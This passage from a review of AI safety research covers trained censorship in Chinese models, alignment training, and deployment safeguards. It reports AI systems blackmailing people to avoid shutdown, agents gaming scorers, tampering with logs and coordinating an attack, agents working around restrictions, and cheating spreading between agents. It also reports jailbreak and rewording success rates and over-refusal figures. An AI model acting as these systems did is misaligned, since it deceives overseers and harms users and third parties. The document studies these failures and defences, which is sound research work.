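In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names in the requests. When asked in English, the four main Chinese models refused 86% of requests set in China, 24% of those set in a foreign democracy, and 29% of those set in an invented place. Kimi K2.6 offered a practical plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but for a Chinese city it directed the user to official channels.

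The models refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the activity supported the government. Political scientists have found a similar pattern in Chinese censorship of social media, which often leaves criticism up but removes calls to act together. The models were less selective, refusing 42% of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of helping, three of the four models correctly identified such criticism as not mobilising anyone 95% of the time. The models could tell the difference, but training had set a broader limit on what they would help with than the one political scientists attribute to the Chinese state.

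Across all the models Liu and colleagues tested, how often a model refused was essentially unrelated to how well its refusals survived rewording. When they reworded requests that the Chinese models had refused in English, the models complied in 74.5% of cases. Only Claude and Gemini both refused often and resisted rewording well. These are early results, and all the models from the larger companies ran on services that may have added their own filters.

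### Censorship in the weights and around them

A refusal from an online service could come from the model or from a filter around it, and the wording can help show which. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) sorts refusals into error messages, prewritten messages, and replies that the model generated. Error messages and prewritten messages suggest an outside filter, while generated replies suggest that the refusal came from the model. The wording isn't conclusive, since a model may decline simply because it doesn't recognise a name.

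Some censorship happens outside the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 Max service answered some sensitive questions with an error code, which suggests that a filter blocked them before they reached the model. Such filters can be crude. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight Chinese models on questions about company reports and recorded 18 lasting refusals in 23,736 attempts, mostly where the text mentioned Chinese political leaders. In a separate set of 20 refusals by Kimi K2.6, six concerned Nintendo's annual report, which contained nothing politically sensitive.

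Running a model from its downloaded weights shows whether its censorship was trained in, because the company's outside filters don't come with the weights. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek's R1 censored its answers when people ran it on their own computers as well as in the company's chatbot. The study collected 10,030 questions that R1 censored but that three other models did not flag as harmful. R1 refused openly in 3% of its answers to these questions. In the other 97% it gave a stock reply favourable to China, which a count of refusals alone would have missed.

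Naseh and colleagues put the same questions to related models. DeepSeek-V3, the general model that contributed to R1's training, censored 13% of them when run on Microsoft's cloud service. This suggests that much of R1's censorship came from its later training, though the comparison exaggerates the difference because the researchers had chosen questions that R1 had failed. Six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers censored 0.3% or less. However, Rager and colleagues found that one of these six, a 70-billion-parameter model, refused a range of Chinese political subjects. Both results may be right, because Rager and colleagues were searching for subjects the model would refuse, while Naseh and colleagues used a fixed list.

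Adding censorship to a model takes little work. Naseh and colleagues mixed 30 censored answers about Taiwan into 1,000 training examples for a small Qwen model. The model then censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, with little change in its mathematics and science scores. It also censored more questions on other Chinese subjects that the training examples did not cover.

A government can also influence models without asking their developers to do anything. *State media control influences large language models* (2026), a study in *Nature*, found that extra pretraining on media coordinated by the Chinese state made an open-weight model's answers about China's institutions and leaders more favourable. Commercial models also gave more favourable answers in Chinese than in English, as would be expected if state media made up a larger share of their Chinese training data than of their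 English data.

### How Perplexity retrained DeepSeek R1

In early 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, set out to remove the censorship from R1. According to Naseh and colleagues, the company identified about 300 censored topics and retrained the model on 40,000 prompts in several languages. It published the new weights as R1 1776.

In *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the weights, Perplexity says that human reviewers and AI judges assessed how likely the model was to evade or sanitise its answers to more than 1,000 sensitive questions. The company reports that the model was "fully 'uncensored'" and reasoned as well as the original. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* lists the general knowledge, reading and mathematics tests used to compare the two models.

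Naseh and colleagues then put their 10,030 questions to R1 1776 and found no censored answers. They had also found a way to get the original R1 to answer almost all of the same questions. Comparing the two models' answers, one AI judge rated the original's more accurate 58% of the time, and a second did so 62.5% of the time. In one case, R1 1776 wrongly named a dissident as a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for political reform. AI judges can be wrong, but these results suggest that the original weights already held much of the suppressed information and that retraining added some mistakes.

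Rager and colleagues found that the censorship could also come back after compression, which stores each weight less precisely to make a model cheaper to run. The compressed 70-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's model refused questions in ten groups of Chinese political subjects, while the uncompressed version answered them. Perplexity had tested the uncompressed model but used the compressed one in its own service. It had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

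Retraining had apparently suppressed the old refusals without erasing them, much as unlearning can leave knowledge in a model. Ordinary safety training could likewise suppress a behavior without erasing it, so a developer that tests one version of a model and releases a compressed one can't assume that both will refuse the same requests.

### Why a censor can succeed where a safeguard fails

Perplexity's work shows that a company with the weights and enough resources can undo restrictions trained into a model. Other people can then download the retrained model, and Perplexity's page recorded about 57,000 downloads of R1 1776 in a single month. But DeepSeek had left the censored information in its model, so this is little evidence about whether someone could add knowledge that a model never had. If Chinese developers filtered their data thoroughly, retraining would have to supply the missing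 history. That would still be easier than restoring the virology that O'Brien and colleagues removed, because accounts of the Tiananmen protests are plentiful outside China.

Most people never retrain a model and often accept the first answer from the service they use. Liu and colleagues compare trained censorship to what the political scientist Margaret Roberts calls friction. Friction makes information harder to get without making it unavailable, and even a small extra effort puts many people off.

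Censorship can therefore succeed even if it often fails, because it only needs to influence the typical user. Suppose a million people ask about a banned event and 1% of them get round the restriction. The other 990,000 still see the approved version, and a government might be content with that. A safeguard against catastrophic misuse has to stop even the most determined user. If a million people asked for instructions for a biological weapon and 1% got round the restriction, 10,000 people would have them, and one could be enough to cause a disaster.

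Repeated attempts widen the difference. If a model blocked 90% of forbidden requests and each attempt were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of getting at least one answer:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Real attempts aren't independent, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure. An attacker who gets a refusal knows exactly what is being withheld, while a person reading a stock reply about Taiwan may not realise anything is missing and so may have no reason to try again.

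The evidence that censorship succeeds is also limited, because Pan and Xu, and Liu and colleagues, measured what models said, not what readers came to believe. Censorship also relies on restricting foreign services, not just on training. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and the Interim Measures let regulators act against other foreign services that break the rules. A user in Beijing who distrusts a local chatbot can't easily compare its answer with an uncensored one.

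## Can training limit what an AI system itself tries to do?

Filtering, unlearning and refusal training mostly limit misuse. To counter misalignment, developers also try to train models to behave in the ways they want, such as being honest, following the rules of a task and accepting correction. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that training can greatly change a model's behavior, sometimes with very little data. But the changes can spread further than intended, or fade in situations unlike those in training. It is also hard to tell whether a model holds a value or has only learned to act as if it does.

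### Misbehaviour without dangerous knowledge

A misaligned system may not need dangerous knowledge to do harm. In a test that Anthropic published in 2025, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut the model down. Models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed people in tests like this. Blackmail requires a model to read the messages, work out what the executive fears, plan a few steps ahead and write persuasively. A good email assistant needs the same skills, and a model trained on no virology could have all of them.

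A developer who trained these skills away would have little left to sell, so the remaining option is to shape the system's goals, which Bostrom called motivation selection. This is probably harder than removing knowledge if, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest, a tendency doesn't come from a few documents that a filter could remove.

### Training on text about good and bad AI

AI models may learn bad conduct from the way people write about AI. The internet has many science fiction stories about murderous computers and many research papers about deceptive ones. A model that is trained on these texts and then given the role of an AI assistant may behave like the AIs they describe. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

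*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea by comparing four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary data, and another on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI, about 9% of documents. The other two were trained on ordinary data plus about 1% of extra documents written by AI models. These were news articles, stories and papers in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts for stated reasons. The AI takes the aligned action in one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's.

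The researchers then gave the models short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current AI's values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training data | Questions the added documents covered | Questions they did not cover |
|---|---|---|
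| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering out bad ones, even on questions the documents didn't cover. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. The model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI did no worse than chance (50%), and it matched the ordinary model on the questions the documents didn't cover.

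The benefit of the good examples lasted through post-training. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Developers may not need to restart pretraining, because adding the examples only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well. Training on the examples lowered the average score on seven ability tests by two to four points. Tice and colleagues point out that choosing between two written options is a simple test, and that their models were too weak to attempt realistic tasks.

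In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI tested the method on a stronger model, about the size of its o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI, another on the same number about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then gave all three practice in mathematics and coding, but no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. On most tests of realistic conversation, the copy trained on documents about aligned AI did no better than the copy trained on those about misaligned AI. Averaged over tests in which the model acted as an agent, all three did about the same.

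On several conversation tests, both specially trained copies did better than the untreated one. OpenAI suggests that training on text about alignment of either kind may make the subject more prominent to the model. The company used only one kind of document and about 340 million tokens, so a larger or more varied collection might have a greater effect. For now, the large effect that Tice and colleagues found applies to small models answering questions much like those in their training documents.

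### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw, with no comment or explanation. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

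The model also changed outside of coding. When a user said they were fed up with their husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. When asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it said that AIs should enslave humans. On eight questions chosen to bring out misaligned answers, it gave them 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

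In control experiments, the effect didn't appear when models were trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example for a security class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model picks up on the malicious intent implied by secretly giving people dangerous code, and takes on more of that character. Models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did so without becoming broadly malicious, while the insecure-code models usually still refused those requests. A model can therefore be open to misuse without being broadly misaligned, or the reverse, so a test for one problem may miss the other.

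Later studies have confirmed the effect but differ on how common it is and what causes it. Most of the early training data came from AI models, so *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used answers that people had written to chemistry questions online. Training on the most downvoted answers made models broadly misaligned. Training on the most upvoted answers did too, though less strongly, and malicious intent does not easily explain that effect.

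*Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, raises a similar doubt. In its experiments, models were fine-tuned on harmless but odd preferences about either aesthetics or toilet humour. About 5% of their coherent answers then counted as misaligned, close to the 4% that an earlier study had found after training on malicious code. Any unusual fine-tuning may therefore be enough to produce low rates of misalignment. This explanation is less convincing for rates of 20% or 50%, particularly as GPT-4o remained well behaved after training on secure code.

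Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of twelve open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In most cases, stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept over 90% of the improvement on the task. Betley and colleagues, based on a smaller Qwen model, had doubted that early stopping would help. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers eight open-weight models and thirteen datasets, found no clear relationship between misalignment and model size. It also found that a low overall rate of misalignment can hide a large change in one behaviour, and that deception rose especially consistently. Researchers who count only an overall rate may therefore disagree partly because they are measuring different mixtures of behaviour.

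Remedies for emergent misalignment are also uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but that this depended on superficial features of the data. When the researchers evened out those features, they could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again. Other remedies can leave the misaligned behaviour in place but limit it to particular triggers, according to a survey of this work in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). Tice and colleagues found that their good examples gave no protection against emergent misalignment.

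A more promising approach is to look for problems in the data before training. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), an AI model reads a dataset and rates how strongly it would push a model towards misbehaviour. These ratings, combined with how often each failure usually occurs and the model's earlier tendencies, predicted failures much better than chance across 17 models and 32 datasets. A developer could use these predictions to clean up its data, though the forecasts could still miss some failures.

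Learning to cheat on rewarded tasks can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment, published by Anthropic in 2025, with a model trained on real coding exercises from the development of Claude. After learning to cheat on them, the model hid its intentions, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged safety tools. This is more worrying than the result with insecure code because every major developer trains models by rewarding them on coding tasks, whereas no developer would deliberately train on hidden security flaws.

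### Teaching principles and the reasons for them

If models generalise from the apparent reasons behind their training examples, a developer could try supplying those reasons. Anthropic does this with Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants its Claude models to have. It trains the models on AI-written documents that discuss the constitution, conversations that apply it, and rewarded practice.

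*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how the blackmail test led Anthropic to rely more on this approach. The paper traces the blackmail by Claude 4 models mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations. When a model had to act alone with tools, it seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In one test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

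The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios in which an AI resists a similar temptation. This reduced the rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and adding more such examples lowered it to about 1%.

They then got the same result with 1/28 as much data, using conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These looked nothing like the test, because the model had no tools and nothing at stake. The most important step was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution; without it, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later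 rewarded practice.

This is a better result than OpenAI got from stories about aligned AI. Anthropic combined documents describing one character in detail with examples of good conduct, which may have given the model more to learn from. The two companies also used different models and tests, and nobody has compared the two methods directly.

The reasons given for a behavior can steer what a model learns from being trained on it. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two copies of a small model on documents that explained a preference for some cheeses over others, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed the preference to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American things. Both copies then received identical training in preferring those cheeses. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport,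 while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

The same method was also used to train models on documents explaining why an AI should accept being replaced, and then on examples of good conduct. This reduced harmful actions in blackmail-style tests from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on examples with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. With enough examples, though, this simpler method worked as well on one of the models.

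Li and colleagues also took five rules and added either the reasons for each one or a longer list of detailed rules. Both additions helped, but explanations did more to stop a model from twisting a rule to justify harm. In one model, such cases fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with the longer list.

### Holding a value or showing it

A model could learn to recite its principles without acting on them, or act on them only in situations that resemble a test. Kutasov and colleagues tested for the first problem by comparing how well their experimental models remembered the constitution with how they behaved. Models that remembered more also blackmailed less, which suggests they had absorbed some of the content. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5, whose score for blackmail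 was zero.

The researchers had also seen training improve a model's test score more than its behavior elsewhere. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios.

Developers can test models in situations the training never covered. Opus 4.5 did well on many of these tests, which is some evidence of a general change. But new tests keep finding new failures. In July 2026 Anthropic described agents that altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. If a model can recognise tests, even a perfect record would not show that the change was general. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity or read its written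 reasoning, though reading the reasoning is mainly monitoring.

Different parts of training can also push a model's values in different directions. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels followed the open model Olmo through post-training. Its safety-related values strengthened while it learned from example answers, then weakened when it trained on preferences between answers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that the models that score answers during training, which are themselves built from language models, keep some of the values they picked up in pretraining. They can then pass these values on to the model being trained.

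Some people doubt that a trained character would remain safe in a far more capable system. The forum essay *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* predicts that the motives and quirks strengthened in post-training would mostly persist as a model became superintelligent, including any bad ones the developer had rewarded by mistake. Kutasov and colleagues say that aligning superintelligent models is an unsolved problem, and that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

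### Ten failures that can be measured

When a failure is easy to measure, AI systems can already help to fix it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how the task is graded). The agents repaired small models, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent worked for up to 48 hours, searching the literature, proposing a training method, trying it for about 30 minutes on one chip and using the score to choose its next attempt.

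The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% on a test would close half of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers took the geometric mean of the results from three to five tests for each failure, so a method scored zero overall if even one test showed no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability.

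For all ten failures, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which human researchers proposed methods, the agents took about six hours on average to beat the best human method. The comparison favours the agents, because the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts.

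The agents also showed the failures they were meant to fix. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including secret attempts to use forbidden test data. The researchers could catch this because they knew what an honest run looked like. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of alignment research is too vague for such checks. An AI could make a convincing case that its successor is safe, and neither people nor other AIs might notice the errors in it, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. The deception test in the experiment by Chen and colleagues checks whether a model under pressure states something it appears to know is false. Scores on such tests don't show whether a model would deceive its developers over months for a purpose of its own.

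### A system with no goals of its own

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building a system with no aims, which they call Scientist AI. The methods described so far all try to give an agent good aims. Bengio and colleagues argue that training models to imitate people, please them and complete tasks, as companies do today, can produce deception and unwanted goals such as self-preservation. Scientist AI would instead learn to explain observations and predict what follows from them. One part would generate theories about the world, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are.

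If this worked, the system would have no reason to deceive anyone, because no answer would serve its interests better than another. It would resemble Bostrom's oracle, but it would be restricted by its training objective as well as by how people use it.

One objection is that someone could turn the system into an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, report the result and repeat. The program would supply the goal, and the system would supply the knowledge needed to pursue it. Training can't rule this out, since a system that predicts the results of actions well can always help someone choose between them. A person would at least have written down the agent's goal, which reduces the danger of hidden aims but not of misuse.

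Another objection is that customers want agents. If a company sold only explanations, its customers would have to do the work themselves. Bengio and colleagues accept that the leading companies are concentrating on agents, and the market has since moved further in that direction.

The researchers' main answer to both objections is that Scientist AI would be useful even in a world full of agents. It could act as a guardrail by estimating how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and the operator could block the action if the probability was too high. They also think a system without goals could speed up scientific research, including AI safety research, and so provide many of the benefits people want from agents. They hope this will persuade developers and policymakers to change course. Persuasion may not be enough while agents are profitable, which is one reason some people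 want a legal ban on superintelligence.

The guardrail is the stronger of these answers, but it has limits. Suppose the operator blocks any action with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm, and its agents take ten million actions just below that limit. Even if every risk estimate is right, about 100 of those actions will cause serious harm. A stricter limit would block more useful work. The guardrail must also assess the agent's plans accurately, which gets harder as agents improve. It protects only the operators who choose to use it, so it would work as a deployment control. Its reliability would still depend on how its developers trained it.

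### What agents did in 2026

The largest known case of agents misbehaving together happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work separately. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

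In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation for which two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the cheat, and tried to tamper with logs. A reader pointed out in the paper's online discussion that at least one agent called the plan malicious and declined to take part.

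OpenAI had said that the agents were after the solutions to the test, but the investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. Either way, the agents were pursuing a high score, which looks more like an exaggerated version of what training rewards than a wish for power. That makes little difference to Hugging Face, but it suggests a specific fault in training. Developers reward agents for passing automatic checks, so an agent may learn to prioritize passing the check over doing the task. METR had already concluded in its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) that models know this kind of cheating goes against users' intentions and do it anyway.

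Nobody has yet shown publicly that OpenAI's training caused the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent investigators to study how training and working conditions produce such motives.

Anthropic's incidents from the same summer are less clear evidence of misalignment. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes tests in which the company told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model attacked a real company's website in four runs, and another uploaded malicious software to a public library. These models were doing roughly what they were asked to do, but they had been given false information about where they were. Training in better values might have made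 them more suspicious, but the immediate fault was in the test.

The cases Anthropic reported in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* fit misalignment better. Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. One model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal. But these models came from the company that has published the most about teaching principles, so such training doesn't yet prevent an agent from putting its task ahead of a restriction.

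### Cheating that spreads between agents

A model's behavior also depends on the other agents around it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told the agent to report a task that it couldn't complete properly. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. The table gives that model's results in several of them.

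| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, told that code passing the tests is accepted, no earlier work to see | 33% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| Saw a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |

The weights were the same throughout, so the differences came from what the agents saw. Vaid suggests that agents treat acceptance as a kind of permission. The agents also saw a method that works, which may be why many copied the cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it.

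In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Warnings helped much less once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

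After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. But when a new agent took over with only written notes, the difference nearly disappeared, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem. The experiments covered only programming tasks with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them.

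A developer who tests models only on their own could therefore approve a model that cheats in a team. Training may still make a difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

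## Can controls applied at deployment do the work instead?

A developer that can't reliably train a danger out of a model can try to contain it while people use the model. This has worked well against misuse of closed-weight models at the companies that invest most in it. In June 2026, Anthropic publicly released a model with exceptional hacking ability, and outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around its safeguards without finding one. But such controls cover only the copies that a developer runs, and they are much less effective against misalignment.

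### One model with two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model at the same price. Fable 5 was open to everyone and had safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had its cyber safeguards lifted and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software and infrastructure.

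Anthropic split the release because of Mythos 5's ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the model did this better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. It had kept an earlier model of this class, Mythos Preview, from the public since April for the same reason, and had said it would release models with such abilities widely only once it had strong enough safeguards.

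Anthropic also planned trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a version with fewer restrictions. Security organisations could apply for Mythos 5. A small number of life scientists would get the model with its biology and chemistry safeguards removed but its cyber safeguards still on. Each group would have the abilities its work required without Anthropic having to train a second model.

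### What happens to a request

Safety classifiers check the requests and answers in each conversation with Fable 5 for dangerous cyber work, biology and chemistry, and attempts to distil the model's abilities into a competitor's. Anthropic later published the four categories that its cyber classifiers are meant to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
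| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, testing a company's defences by attacking them | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, fixing known flaws, installing patches | Allow, with some blocked by mistake |

The second row is the hardest to handle. A security firm that a bank has hired to break into its network does much the same work as a criminal, and only the bank's permission separates them. A classifier that has only the conversation to go on can't check that permission, so these cases require trusted access.

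Anthropic also blocks many requests that it believes are harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A request has to look clearly safe to get through. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and accepted that it would block more requests from legitimate users.

A wider margin stops more harmful requests but can also block many more harmless ones. In an invented example, a model gets ten million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest lets 50 harmful requests through and blocks about 100,000 harmless ones. With a wider margin, it might catch 99% and wrongly block 4%, which would stop 40 more harmful requests but block about 300,000 more harmless ones.

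Anthropic reduces this drawback by passing requests flagged by a classifier to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and notifying the user. Someone with an innocent question still gets a decent reply, and an attacker gets only the help already available from Opus 4.8. Anthropic says this fallback was used in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Individual users can differ widely from that average. A novelist might never trigger the fallback, but a biologist would have triggered it constantly at launch, when Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

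One launch safeguard was designed to secretly make Fable 5 less effective for people using it to develop competing language models, according to a passage from Anthropic's system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. A researcher whom the system caught by mistake would have received worse work and had no reason to suspect it. Anthropic later revised the system card and replaced this safeguard with a fallback to an Opus model.

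### Why Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days

A classifier can miss an attack spread over many requests that are each harmless on their own. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic from business customers and other companies' cloud services. Its staff can search the records for patterns, study new jailbreaks and find harmless requests that the classifiers are blocking. The company says that it will not train models on this data, that it logs all human access to it, and that it deletes nearly all of it after 30 days.

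Anthropic's record-keeping is a real drawback for a hospital or bank with its own secrecy rules. The company acknowledged the harm to its customer relations but considered the records necessary because it did not expect its classifiers to stop everything.

Anthropic uses defence in depth. It trains the model to decline dangerous requests, puts classifiers around it, controls who gets which version and looks for abuse afterwards. If refusals stopped 90% of 1,000 harmful attempts and classifiers stopped 99% of the remaining 100, one attempt would succeed. This assumes that the two layers fail independently. If half of the attempts that got past the refusals also got past the classifiers for the same reason, 50 would succeed.

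Refusal training is a restriction at source, so Fable 5's record doesn't measure deployment controls alone. Anthropic published one result that comes closer to doing so. Its classifiers kept the model from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, though nobody in that test was trying to evade them.

### What outside testers found

The most serious failure is a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of harmful requests. Anthropic ran an outside bug bounty, which pays people to find faults, and in more than 1,000 hours nobody found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The outside testing organisations Anthropic hired had not found one for long agent tasks either. When one partner sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, the model complied with none of them.

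AISI, the UK institute, did better, making progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short first period of testing. This suggests that a patient expert team might find one. Real attackers could also spend much longer than the bounty's 1,000 hours. If 1,000 of them each tried for an hour, they would match that total in an afternoon, although they would also leave Anthropic 1,000 hours of suspicious traffic to examine.

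Anthropic thinks it probably can't prevent every jailbreak, and aims to make the remaining ones so slow and expensive that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale. There is some evidence that the industry is moving in this direction. The UK government reported in December 2025 that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, a roughly 40-fold increase. AISI still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested.

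### FAR.AI's comparison of four developers

Progress at one company does not protect the public from a model made by another. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, ran the same attacks on four companies' leading models (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled with expert guidance, using harmful requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. It called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of these areas.

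| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert-guided ones | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The gap between the two pairs is very large. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI credits the stronger results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. It adds that for every weakness it found, other developers already use a defence, and that the methods are public. Its minimum standard requires only that companies adopt them. Newer models aren't always more secure. For example, Grok 4.5 had none of the universal biology jailbreaks that experts had found in Grok 4.3, but it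 had as many or more in each of the other areas.

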